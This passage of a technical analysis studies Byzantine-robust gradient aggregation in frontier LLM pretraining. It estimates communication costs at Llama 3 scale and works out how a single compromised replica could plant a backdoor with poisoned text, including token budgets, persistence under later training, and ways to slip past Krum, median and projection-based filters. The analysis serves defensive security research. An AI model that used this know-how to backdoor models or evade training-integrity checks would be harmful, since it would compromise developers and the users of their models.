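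They also planted backdoors, with 12 of the 51 workers corrupt. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image, meant to make the model choose class 0. The attackers trained a backdoored model while keeping it close to the honest one, then limited each parameter to within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. On MNIST, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of triggered images under all three robust rules, and accuracy on normal images fell by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% to 95% of triggered images, but normal accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. With plain averaging, it worked on only 37% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10. Averaging was not a reliable defence either, because a stronger version of the attack reached 100% on MNIST.

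### What a lone worker can do

The formula from Baruch and colleagues gives the largest z that lets the attackers control the median. The attackers need a majority, so if m of the n workers are corrupt, s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m honest workers must have values further out than theirs. The largest z is where the normal distribution function Φ(z) reaches (n − s)/n.

If 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, s = 26 − 24 = 2 and 48/50 = 0.96, so z is 1.75. If 1 of 128 is corrupt, s = 65 − 1 = 64 and 64/128 = 0.5, so z is zero. A lone worker therefore cannot use this attack against the median or the trimmed mean. By the same formula, 45 of the 128 replicas would have to be corrupt for z to reach one standard deviation.

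But a lone worker can still shift the median without controlling it. If it sends a very low value for some parameter, the median moves down by half the gap between two neighbouring honest values. With 127 honest values from a normal distribution, this shift is about 0.01 standard deviations. Under plain averaging, a worker that stays one standard deviation below the mean moves the result by 1/128, or about 0.008, standard deviations. Either shift is too small to reverse the sign of a parameter's gradient unless the honest workers' aggregate gradient for that parameter is even smaller.

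Small shifts could still matter over many steps. If the honest gradients for a parameter have no consistent direction, the random error in the average of 128 values is about 0.09 standard deviations, and AdamW divides the average by roughly this amount. A steady shift of 0.008 standard deviations then moves the parameter by about 9% of the learning rate per step. After about 130 steps, the total drift would be as large as the typical random movement over the same period. This is a rough estimate, and honest gradients would counteract the drift as soon as it raised the loss on ordinary text, but not if it affected only text containing a rare trigger.

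Under Krum, a single malicious worker could determine the whole update, which is worse than its 0.8% share of a clipped average. Baruch and colleagues note that only one worker has to send the malicious vector, because Krum selects just one vector. If each of d parameters has independent noise with variance σ², two honest gradients are separated by a squared distance of about 2dσ². A malicious vector that differs from the honest mean by z standard deviations in every parameter, but has no noise of its own, is at a squared distance of only about (1 + z²)dσ² from each honest gradient. So for any z below 1, the malicious vector gets the lowest score and Krum selects it. The attacker needs a good estimate of the honest mean, which it could try to build from its own gradients over several steps.

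### Momentum, mixing and adaptive clipping

In a single step, the server can't distinguish a bad vector within the honest spread from an honest one. Over many steps, the two differ because honest noise changes direction, while a deliberate push does not. Worker momentum uses this difference by having each worker send a running average of its own gradients, vᵢ ← (1 − η)vᵢ + ηgᵢ, to which the server applies a robust rule. If η is 0.1 and the true gradient changes slowly, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the honest noise by a factor of about 4.4. A steady push of one original standard deviation is then more than four of the reduced standard deviations from the mean.

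Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, which makes honest vectors more alike before the server applies a rule such as the median. Adaptive clipping sets its threshold at each step from the lengths of the incoming vectors, for example by shortening the longest to match the next longest. This avoids guessing a fixed threshold, but like all clipping it limits only the length of a bad vector.

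In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) combined momentum and mixing with a robust rule, then scaled the result so that every update had a set length. In their tests, 3 of 20 workers were malicious. One test trained a GPT-style model with about 400,000 parameters to predict Shakespeare character by character. Under an attack based on *A Little Is Enough*, with z = 1, their method reached a perplexity of 10.6 to 10.7, depending on the rule. Lower is better, and random guessing gives more than 60. The results table has no run without an attack, so it is unclear how much damage remained. The model was about a million times smaller than the largest Llama 3 model.

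Their theorem shows that after K steps, the smallest expected gradient on honest data is at most a term that shrinks as K^(−1/4), plus 4κζ. Here κ measures the weakness of the rule (by a slightly different definition from κ*) and ζ measures how much the workers' data differ. This is encouraging for a data centre, because if every worker draws from the same shuffled dataset, ζ is zero and the second term vanishes. But the first term shrinks slowly, falling only by a factor of about 33 over the 1.2 million steps planned for Llama 3.

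The theorem also covers only the loss on honest data. Convergence does not rule out a backdoor, because none of that data contains the trigger and a backdoored model can have a gradient of zero on it. An attacker might not need to construct a false vector, since poisoned text can produce gradients that look ordinary. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RandEigen has a similar limit, since an attack could achieve its goal without biasing any one step by much.

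Huang and colleagues showed that small, consistent changes can get past RandEigen when people fine-tune a language model together. In their scenario, the server is the adversary. Honest participants want to leave a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices, so that they can later prove the model was trained on their data. Most existing watermarks did not survive RandEigen. Huang and colleagues' method, CamoMark, adjusts the model's internal representation of the watermarked text until the resulting gradients resemble those from clean text. The signal in each update is small but builds up over the rounds.

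The CamoMark experiments used Pythia, Qwen and LLaMA models. In one Qwen experiment, watermarking 3.3% of the data gave a p-value of 0.018, meaning that a model without the watermark would show a signal this strong less than 2% of the time. With 13.3%, the p-value fell to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Even the smaller share is about four times what one of 128 replicas contributes, and a faint pattern in word choice is much easier to implant than a working backdoor.

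## Cost calculations: robust aggregation at frontier scale

All the robust rules compare the workers' vectors with one another. Engineers design training clusters to add up these vectors in transit, which moves less data than collecting them individually. Most of the overhead of robust aggregation comes from having to collect them.

### What an all-reduce hides

Many systems sum gradients around a ring. Suppose four workers each split their gradient into four pieces. Worker 1 sends its first piece to worker 2, which adds its own first piece and sends the sum to worker 3, and so on until worker 4 holds the total for that piece. The other pieces travel the same way from different starting points. Each worker receives one unmixed quarter of its neighbour's gradient, and everything else it receives is already a sum.

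A robust rule needs more than the sum of the workers' gradients, because the sum doesn't determine their median or the distances between them. For example, two workers that send 0 and 2 produce the same sum as two that both send 1, although the distance between the values is different.

The workers can also exchange pieces of their gradients directly. Each one sends its first piece to worker 1, its second piece to worker 2, and so on, so worker 1 receives every worker's version of the first piece before adding them. No worker receives anyone else's complete gradient, but together they hold all the information a robust rule needs. This exchange, sometimes called a butterfly all-reduce, moves the same number of bytes as the ring.

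### One server or 16,384 GPUs

The simplest arrangement, in which every replica sends its gradient to one server, is also the worst to run. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a gradient in 16-bit numbers takes up 810 GB, so 128 replicas send 104 TB per step. Llama 3's software summed gradients in 32-bit numbers, which doubles both figures.

Meta gave each GPU a network link of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second. A server with eight such links would need more than four minutes to receive the 16-bit gradients. A training step takes about 6 seconds, assuming six operations per parameter per token and the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta reported for each GPU.

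In a sharded exchange, every GPU does part of the server's job. Llama 3's main layout spread each replica over 128 GPUs, so each GPU computed the gradient for about 3.2 billion parameters. The 128 GPUs in the same position in different replicas can divide those parameters into shards of 25 million, with each GPU responsible for one shard. Each GPU sends the other 127 shards to the GPUs responsible for them and receives 127 other versions of its own shard.

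| Per step | One server | Each GPU in a sharded exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data received, 16-bit | 104 TB | 6.3 GB |
| Data received, 32-bit | 207 TB | 12.6 GB |
| Time to receive it, 32-bit | 8.6 minutes | 0.25 seconds |
| Operations for Krum's distances | 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹¹ |

These are estimates rather than measurements. They assume that the layers divide evenly, that each replica exchanges its gradient once per step, and that every link runs at full speed.

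Krum uses the distance between every pair of vectors. With 128 replicas there are 8,128 pairs, and each pair takes three operations per parameter (subtract, square, add). Each GPU does this for its own shard in about 10 milliseconds at 60 trillion operations per second, which is close to an H100's maximum in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The GPUs then add up their partial results in one all-reduce of 8,128 numbers. The arithmetic is about 0.02% of the work in a training step, and would still be under 1% with 750 replicas and the same batch.

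The median also takes little compute. A standard sorting network orders 128 values with 1,792 comparisons per parameter, fewer than the number of gradient pairs Krum compares.

### Memory, overlap and local sums

A GPU that keeps all 128 versions of its shard in 32-bit numbers needs 12.7 GB, or 16% of an H100's memory. This doesn't depend on the number of replicas, since more replicas mean smaller shards. The incoming versions take up as much space as the gradient the GPU sends out, so they could overwrite that gradient if it isn't needed again.

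With the median or the trimmed mean, a GPU can finish one layer, discard the 128 versions of its gradient and reuse the memory for the next layer while the backward pass is still running. Krum can't choose a gradient for any layer until it has computed distances over the whole model. The GPUs can still exchange data during the backward pass, but they have to keep everything they receive. If they lack the memory, they can discard the versions after measuring the distances and send the chosen gradients again, which adds traffic after the backward pass has ended. Running Krum separately on each layer would avoid the wait, but it could then select a bad worker's gradient for some layers even if it rejected that worker's gradient for others.

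Averaging also lets a system add each sequence's gradient to the sum as soon as it is ready. A robust rule needs each replica's total over all 16 sequences. Either the replica waits for the last sequence before sending its total, which leaves little time to overlap communication with computation, or the receiver keeps a separate running total for each of the 128 replicas.

The network may be a bigger problem than the table suggests. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes pods of 3,072 GPUs, with full bandwidth inside each pod and a seventh of that between pods. A pod has room for 24 replicas. With plain averaging, those 24 can add their gradients first and send one sum to the other pods. A robust rule needs each of the 24 gradients separately, so about 10 GB of the 12.6 GB that each GPU sends would travel between pods. At a seventh of the full bandwidth, this takes 1.4 seconds, almost a quarter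 of a step if none of it overlaps with computation.

For the same reason, robust aggregation cannot use summation inside network switches, although that could cut the data each GPU receives from 12.6 GB to about 0.1 GB.

How much local summation a developer can keep depends on what counts as one worker. In Nvidia's pipeline-free layout, 64 GPUs depend on one another's results, and treating the whole group as one worker lets the developer keep summing gradients inside it. To tell apart the group's 16 four-GPU machines, the developer would have to keep 16 versions of each gradient, which could multiply the traffic between groups by 16. This would also achieve little, because a bad machine can corrupt its neighbours' gradients before anyone compares them.

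### The price of a noisier gradient

If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the median of a large sample has about 57% more variance than the mean. The median of 128 gradients is then about as noisy as the average of 81. If noise limits progress, the developer would need about 73 more replicas, or 9,300 GPUs, to make up for it with a bigger batch. This is far more than the overhead from bandwidth and arithmetic. Noise may matter less at the very large batch sizes of frontier training, so this estimate is closer to an upper limit.

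Real gradients are also often skewed, which makes the median biased as well as noisy. In Llama 3's main training phase, each replica processed about 131,000 tokens per step, so a token that occurs less than once in 190,000 will be missing from more than half the replicas. Those replicas compute a gradient of exactly zero for the token's input embedding. The median is then zero too, and the embedding is not updated with the gradients from replicas that had the token. Many of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are this rare. Worker momentum would reduce the effect by spreading each gradient over several steps.

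Rules that discard only a few vectors lose much less speed. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) proposes multi-Bulyan, a variant of Bulyan whose speed is m/n that of averaging when m of the n workers are honest. With one bad replica in 128, the loss is 0.8%.

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) also suits this case. It averages the group of n − f vectors whose two most distant members are closest together. The number of possible groups grows very quickly with f, but with one bad worker in 128 there are only 128, and MDA uses the same distances as Krum. *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) lists the ratio of true gradient to noise that each rule's guarantee requires. With one bad replica in 128, that ratio is 16 for Krum, about 11 for the median and 0.02 for MDA. A developer who worries about exactly one bad replica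 therefore has little reason to use the median. MDA still can't remove a bad vector that stays within the spread of the honest ones.

### Overheads measured in 2019 and 2020

AggregaThor is a version of the TensorFlow training software with built-in robust rules. In *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues measured an overhead over plain TensorFlow of 19% for a weak form of Byzantine resilience and 43% for a strong one. They used 19 workers and assumed that the server was reliable. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) drops that assumption by using several servers, some of which could be malicious, and reports an overhead of about 32%.

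Garfield is a library that adds robust aggregation rules to TensorFlow and PyTorch. In tests by Guerraoui and colleagues, communication caused more than 75% of the overhead and the robust rule itself only 11%. Protecting against malicious servers as well as workers added 53% to the overhead of protecting against workers alone. The overhead depended more on the number of machines than on the size of the model. Byzantine resilience also lowered accuracy by up to 10%, but only in the larger deployments.

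These percentages are a poor guide to a frontier run, because both systems moved whole gradients between machines instead of shards, and sharding the exchange would change the step that added the most overhead. The accuracy loss is harder to dismiss, since no change to the communication network would remove it.

### Secure training without a trusted server

None of these rules helps if the GPU that combines a shard is malicious. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol for this situation. The protocol is designed for volunteers who train a model together over the internet, with no trusted server and with training data that everyone can read. It assumes that fewer than half of the participants, or peers, are malicious.

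1. A public random seed determines which data each peer uses. The peer computes its gradient, splits it into n parts and broadcasts a signed hash of each part.
2. Every peer sends part j to peer j, which checks the hashes and combines the n versions by clipping them around a common centre. It broadcasts a hash of the result, then sends the result to everyone.
3. The peers draw a random number together. Each commits to a secret string by publishing its hash, then all reveal their strings and combine them. Nobody can choose a string after seeing the others.
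4. The random number determines a direction z, which the peers use to check the combined parts.
5. It also picks a few validators, each of which recomputes another peer's gradient instead of doing its own share of the next step. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the peer, and all the others repeat the calculation. They ban the peer if it cheated and the validator if it lied.

The check in step 4 works because of how clipping around a centre ends. If x is the correct result for a part and gᵢ are the versions of it, then

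Σ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0.

Each peer computes the inner product of its own term in this sum with z and broadcasts the result. The n numbers add up to zero if x is correct and almost certainly don't if x is wrong, because the aggregator had to commit to x before anyone knew z. A malicious aggregator can still make the total zero by lying about its own number, so the validators check those numbers as well.

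Exchanging the gradient parts takes the same traffic as an ordinary all-reduce. The protocol adds only hashes and single numbers, about n² of them per peer when there are n peers, and their size doesn't depend on the size of the model. For a model with d parameters, each peer transfers O(d + n²) data, while a central server would have to handle O(dn). With 128 peers and 32-byte hashes, the hashes come to about half a megabyte per peer before any relaying between peers, compared with 12.6 GB of gradient.

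Gorbunov and colleagues first trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 7 of 16 peers malicious. The attacks began at step 1,000 and used one of several methods, including reversed gradients, wrong labels and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The protocol usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Using two validators per step, which took an eighth of the computing power, was enough for the model to recover from every attack. The coordinate-wise median failed to converge even without an attack, which is consistent with the concern about lopsided gradients.

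The larger test pretrained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on text from Wikipedia. With 16 machines, 7 of them malicious, the model recovered from each attack much faster than it could have reached the same loss from scratch. Without an attack, the protocol raised the loss by at most 1.3%. The team then ran the two most damaging attacks once each with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators. The protocol banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150 steps.

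The extra running time was small, though the paper's figures do not quite agree. An average step took 28.56 seconds, and the paper attributes 4.60 seconds of that to aggregation. But separate timings of the aggregation procedure range from 0.36 to 0.94 seconds on a CPU and stay below 0.1 seconds on a GPU, and the paper reports an overhead below 3% in normal operation.

In the ALBERT tests, the attackers did not use *A Little Is Enough* or inner-product manipulation, because both would have required an extra all-reduce among the attackers at every step. None of the attacks was a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the team also tried attackers that cheated only every tenth step. These attackers lasted longer but did less damage.

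A developer would have to make three changes to use the protocol for a run like Llama 3. Each validator would have to be a whole replica of 128 GPUs. The gradient it recomputes would have to match the original bit for bit, or the hashes would differ. The GPUs would also have to share the combined gradient, which the check in step 4 needs. Llama 3's GPUs applied the optimizer to their shards and then shared the new weights instead, so sending the gradient too would increase the traffic.

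### Cheaper aggregation in 2026

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes a median without revealing any participant's value. It picks a number and counts how many participants have a value at or below it, then moves the number up or down and counts again, halving the search range each time. Small committees add up the counts under encryption and check that each participant contributes only a 0 or a 1.

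The team used a model to calculate the resources needed for a million participants and did not run the protocol at that size, although the abstract mentions experiments with up to a million. To compute the median of a single number with 10% of the participants malicious, the busiest participant would transfer 392 GB in a group of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a group of a million. For the learning tests, the team simulated the aggregation rule without the encryption, using 100 participants on small image datasets and 11,850 on a set of handwritten characters.

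The counting idea is more attractive in a data centre, which doesn't need the privacy. Counts are sums, so network switches could add them. Ten rounds of one-byte counts would take 10 bytes per parameter, compared with 4 for an ordinary 32-bit sum. But halving the range ten times divides it into only 1,024 steps, which is coarse for gradients. The system would also need a way to stop a malicious worker from adding 100 to a count instead of 1.

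Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, shorten the vectors instead, by random projection as in RandEigen. The server runs a distance-based rule such as Krum on the short vectors and uses the resulting weights to average the originals. This method does not work for the median or the trimmed mean, because projection mixes the parameters together. For 128 workers and 1.2 million steps, their formula gives short vectors of about 12,000 numbers each, with a 1% risk of failure, if the developer accepts a threefold increase in the bound on the squared error. They report speedups of orders of magnitude on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

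For a sharded run, this saves little, because the distances take only about 0.02% of a step. It also saves little in finding the direction of largest variance, which strong aggregators need. Huang and colleagues call this calculation too computationally demanding for language models in full dimension, but with only 128 vectors, the largest variance can be computed from a 128 × 128 table of their inner products, which takes about as much arithmetic as Krum's distances.

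Projection is not a safe way to save traffic if each replica compresses its own gradient. Each replica would publish its 12,000 projected numbers, the system would use them to choose each replica's weight, and an ordinary all-reduce would then combine the full gradients, with all its local sums intact. But a malicious replica would know the projection by the time it sent its full gradient. It could publish the numbers for an honest gradient, then send that gradient plus any vector that the projection maps to zero. Nearly all of the 405 billion dimensions are available for this. Zuo and colleagues avoid the problem because their server receives every full gradient before compressing it, but that requires the traffic that projection was supposed to save.

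## Experiments: backdoors planted by a data-parallel worker

Researchers have often planted backdoors through a small minority of workers, but almost always in federated learning. For large pretraining runs, the closest evidence comes from experiments that poison a language model's training text, because a worker that computes correct gradients from poisoned text affects the model exactly as if the text had been in the dataset.

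### Federated learning: one participant, one round

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a few randomly chosen participants. Each participant trains it on local data and returns the changes, which the server averages. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one participant could plant a backdoor in a single round. The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model and scales up the changes so that averaging doesn't dilute them. Near the end of training, the honest changes mostly cancel each other out, so the new shared model is almost the same as the attacker's. The paper calls this model replacement.

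The team ran two kinds of test, each for 100 rounds. In the first, 100 participants, ten per round, trained an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. In the second, 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round, trained a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters. The attacker wanted it to predict a chosen word after a chosen phrase. One malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. An attacker who trained on poisoned data but didn't scale up the resulting update failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

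An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the Reddit users, or about eight people, and attacked repeatedly reached an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Eight were enough because the server would choose one of them about once in 100 rounds, and a single scaled-up update could plant the backdoor. Poisoned data alone required 2.5% of users for a similar effect, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 400 users, or 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of participants worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

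These results depend on the server accepting very large updates. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues clipped each participant's update and added random noise, the attacker had to control at least 5% of the 1,000 participants in a round, and for half of the ten trigger sentences they tried, the backdoor update did not fit within the clipping limit.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping more closely. Its 3,383 users each had about 100 images of handwritten digits, and 30 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Unlike in the earlier tests, honest users could hold correctly labelled examples of the same images, so their updates worked against the backdoor.

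The backdoor worked much better with one attacker in every round (3.3% of users) than with one every ten rounds (0.33%). Sun and colleagues concluded that success declines once attackers make up less than 1% of users. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping every update to a maximum length of 3 largely stopped the attack, even with an attacker in every round, and hardly affected normal accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own but was effective with a little added noise.

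An attacker can keep honest users' updates from counteracting a backdoor by choosing inputs that rarely appear in those users' data. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) calls these edge-case backdoors. They make a model fail on inputs that look easy but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. The paper reports that a carefully tuned attack can plant them in models for image classification, text prediction and sentiment analysis. It also argues that finding a backdoor in a federated model would probably take an impractical amount of computation.

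The same principle affects how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops. In the single-update tests, backdoor accuracy fell gradually over the remaining 95 rounds. Backdoors with common trigger phrases faded faster, probably because honest users' data contained those phrases too, but even a fairly poor one lasted for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds faded quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, honest updates are large and teach common patterns, so they overwrite the backdoor, whereas later ones mostly cancel each other out.

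*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually disappear over later rounds.

### One gradient per step

Pretraining a large language model differs from federated learning in several ways, some of which help the attacker.

Model replacement would not work in one step of pretraining. A federated participant returns the result of a whole period of local training, and the server adds it directly to the model. In pretraining, a replica sends one gradient per step, and clipping and the optimizer limit how far the averaged gradient can move the weights. The attacker therefore has to push the weights towards a backdoored model over many steps.

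But an attacker who controls a replica contributes to every step, whereas a Reddit user in the word-prediction test would take part in about one round in 833.

Participants in federated learning have different data, so the server has to accept unusual updates. In pretraining, all the replicas draw from the same shuffled text, so an odd gradient is easier to notice. But if the trigger is an invented phrase, no honest replica will have text containing it, and nothing in the honest replicas' gradients will directly oppose the backdoor. In this respect, pretraining is more like the tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who gave the backdoor images only to the attacker, than those by Sun and colleagues.

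### A replica that trains on poisoned text

Suppose N replicas split a batch into equal shares, B₁ to B_N, and each computes the gradient of the average loss on its share. The average of these gradients is the gradient of the average loss on the whole batch. If the first replica replaces B₁ with poisoned text P and does everything else correctly, the optimizer receives the gradient for P, B₂, …, B_N. It would receive the same gradient if P had been in the dataset and an honest replica had been assigned P instead of B₁.

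A malicious replica can therefore do at least as much as a data poisoner who controls 1/N of the tokens in every batch. It can also send vectors that no text would produce, or choose its text after seeing the current weights. Its text never passes through the filters that developers use to clean a dataset.

An attacker needs only one machine for this if the layout has no pipeline. In Llama 3's layout, the attacker would need the servers at both ends of a replica's pipeline, so the calculations below assume control of more than one server.

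The most useful measurements of how much poisoned text is enough to plant a backdoor come from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

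The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, by more than 200, when an increase of 50 was enough to noticeably degrade the text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

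Earlier work had described the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for several kinds of backdoor. All the models in that study trained on the same amount of text, so it could not show whether the attack depended on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

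The table compares these results with one replica's share of a run that uses Llama 3's main batch size (about 16.8 million tokens) for all 1.2 million planned steps.

| | 1 of 128 replicas | 1 of 4,096 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 0.78% | 0.024% |
| Tokens per step | 131,000 | 4,100 |
| Steps to process 420,000 tokens | about 3 | about 100 |
| Tokens over the whole run | 157 billion | 4.9 billion |
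| Whole run compared with 420,000 tokens | 370,000 times as many | 12,000 times as many |

At about 6 seconds per step, one of 128 replicas would take 20 seconds to process as much text as the 250 documents contain, and one of 4,096 would take about 10 minutes. A run with 4,096 replicas would probably use a larger batch, which would shorten that time. If the attacker spread the 250 documents evenly over the run, the replica would send a malicious gradient in only one step out of 4,800.

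The number of replicas matters more under the older percentage measure. One replica in 128 is about 0.78% of the total, almost eight times the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assumed, while one in 4,096 is about 0.024%, or a quarter of their figure. Even the smaller share may be enough, because *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports in its summary of the same study that backdoors could survive later training at poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

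The figure of 250 documents may be too low for a run with batches as large as Llama 3's, because each document's gradient has less weight in a larger batch. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using batches of about 2.1 million tokens. Llama 3's batches were eight times as large. If the number of documents has to grow in proportion, the attacker would need about 2,000. One of 128 replicas could process that many in 26 steps.

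The Pythia experiments also used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Four batches in which every sequence was poisoned gave a high success rate, whether training was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through. These four batches contain 8.4 million tokens, as much text as one replica in the 128-replica layout processes in 64 steps.

A malicious replica could poison only part of each batch, but this may not be a disadvantage. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples into each batch, the attack required more of them in total. They suspect that success depends on how many separate training steps include some poison. A replica that takes part in every step could add some to each one.

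Even if a frontier model needed 1,000 times as much poisoned text as the models in these experiments, one replica in 128 could supply it in about 3,200 steps, or just over five hours. One replica in 4,096 would need about 100,000 steps, or 9% of the run.

### Lasting until the end of the run

An attacker who keeps control of the machine can add poison until training ends, but one who loses it, perhaps because engineers replace the server, has to rely on the backdoor surviving the clean training that follows.

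In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor faded slowly. Souly and colleagues poisoned the model until the backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they mixed the poison into the batches, but with only three cases to compare, they did not claim a pattern. In another test, they poisoned five batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run and finished the run on clean text. The success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end.

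These tests are short compared with the several hundred thousand steps that could follow an attack in the first half of a frontier run. Waiting until the end also has a drawback, because the learning rate is usually low by then. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, a lower learning rate increased the number of poisoned examples needed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16.

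Early poisoning can also make a backdoor harder to find. Immediately after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes also set off the German response. Clean training quickly removed the response to these phrases, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

### Why averaging diluted earlier backdoors

The calculation above seems to conflict with several experiments in which plain averaging weakened a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancelled most of a data poisoner's contribution. In *A Little Is Enough*, a backdoor sent by almost a quarter of the workers often failed under plain averaging.

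In the federated case, the main reason is probably how participants train. A participant can train until its local copy has learned the backdoor, but the server then shrinks the change, by a factor of 100 in both tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. What remains may not produce the behaviour at all, and honest updates overwrite it if the server doesn't choose the attacker again for many rounds. In pretraining, the poisoned replica computes a new gradient at every step, from a model that already includes the effects of its earlier gradients. Until the model has fully learned the backdoor, the poisoned text keeps producing gradients that strengthen it.

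Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected this difference. They wrote that simple data poisoning "immediately breaks" synchronised training, in which participants' updates go directly into the shared model, but they did not test this claim.

*A Little Is Enough* is harder to dismiss, because its malicious workers did send a gradient at each step. But those gradients were designed to stay within the normal spread and defeat robust aggregation rules, rather than computed from poisoned text, and the models were small image classifiers. Its result shows that averaging can weaken some attacks. The experiments by Souly and colleagues are closer to language-model pretraining, and they planted backdoors with poisoned text that made up a far smaller share of the data than one replica would supply. Averaging over a few thousand replicas is therefore unlikely to prevent a simple backdoor.

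### Small signals under a strong aggregator

A developer could replace the average of the workers' gradients with a robust rule, which might remove the gradients from poisoned text. Huang and colleagues tested something similar in their CamoMark experiments, with watermarks instead of backdoors.

The experiments used 30 participants, two of whom trained on watermarked text. Each of the two had its own secret key and tested only for its own watermark, so each counts separately as 3.3% of the participants. The models had between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Training lasted 150 or 300 rounds and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

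Under plain averaging, three of the four existing watermarks tested were easy to detect afterwards, with p-values all below 0.001 and the lowest about 10⁻⁵⁹. This is further evidence that averaging does not necessarily remove a consistent signal from one participant in 30.

RandEigen removed nearly all of the same signals, but its filtering depended partly on the kind of text. For one watermark, 59% of the marked updates got through when the honest participants also trained on machine-written text, but only 3% did when they trained on human-written text. A malicious replica's updates in pretraining might also be filtered out more often if its poisoned text looked very different from the shared dataset.

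A participant using CamoMark imitated honest updates by estimating them with a second copy of the model trained on clean text. Mixing marked and clean updates in fixed proportions worked for only one of six combinations of model and dataset. CamoMark left a detectable watermark in all six, but the signal was much weaker than under averaging, with p-values from 0.004 to 0.046 (the usual threshold is 0.05).

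A working backdoor needs a much stronger signal than this. But pretraining lasts thousands of times longer than these experiments, so a small, consistent signal would have more time to build up.

Shared data would help the defender, because honest updates vary less when participants' data are alike, making a marked update easier to distinguish. In a separate test with a weaker robust rule, Huang and colleagues varied how much the participants' data differed. The watermark was easiest to detect when the data differed most, with a p-value of about 0.0001, compared with 0.01 when the data were most alike.

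### Simple backdoors and later training

Producing gibberish and switching to German are simple behaviours. An attacker would probably want something more useful, such as a model that answers dangerous requests or leaks private data when triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not by itself show that an attacker could plant a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned text.

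The experiments use simple backdoors for a practical reason. A model that has only been through pretraining will continue a harmful text as readily as any other, so researchers can't tell whether a trigger makes it more likely to do so. Testing a backdoor that elicits harmful text therefore requires a complete pretraining run followed by post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

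Post-training may also remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated post-training by training the poisoned Pythia model on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers. This reduced the success rate of the German backdoor to almost zero, although the examples did not target the trigger. They had also planted a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning, and 100 such examples brought its success rate below 30%.

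*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that made Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, insert a particular encryption key into code. The most successful versions reproduced all 100 characters of the key. After more fine-tuning on clean coding examples, no part of the key appeared, even though none of those examples contained the trigger.

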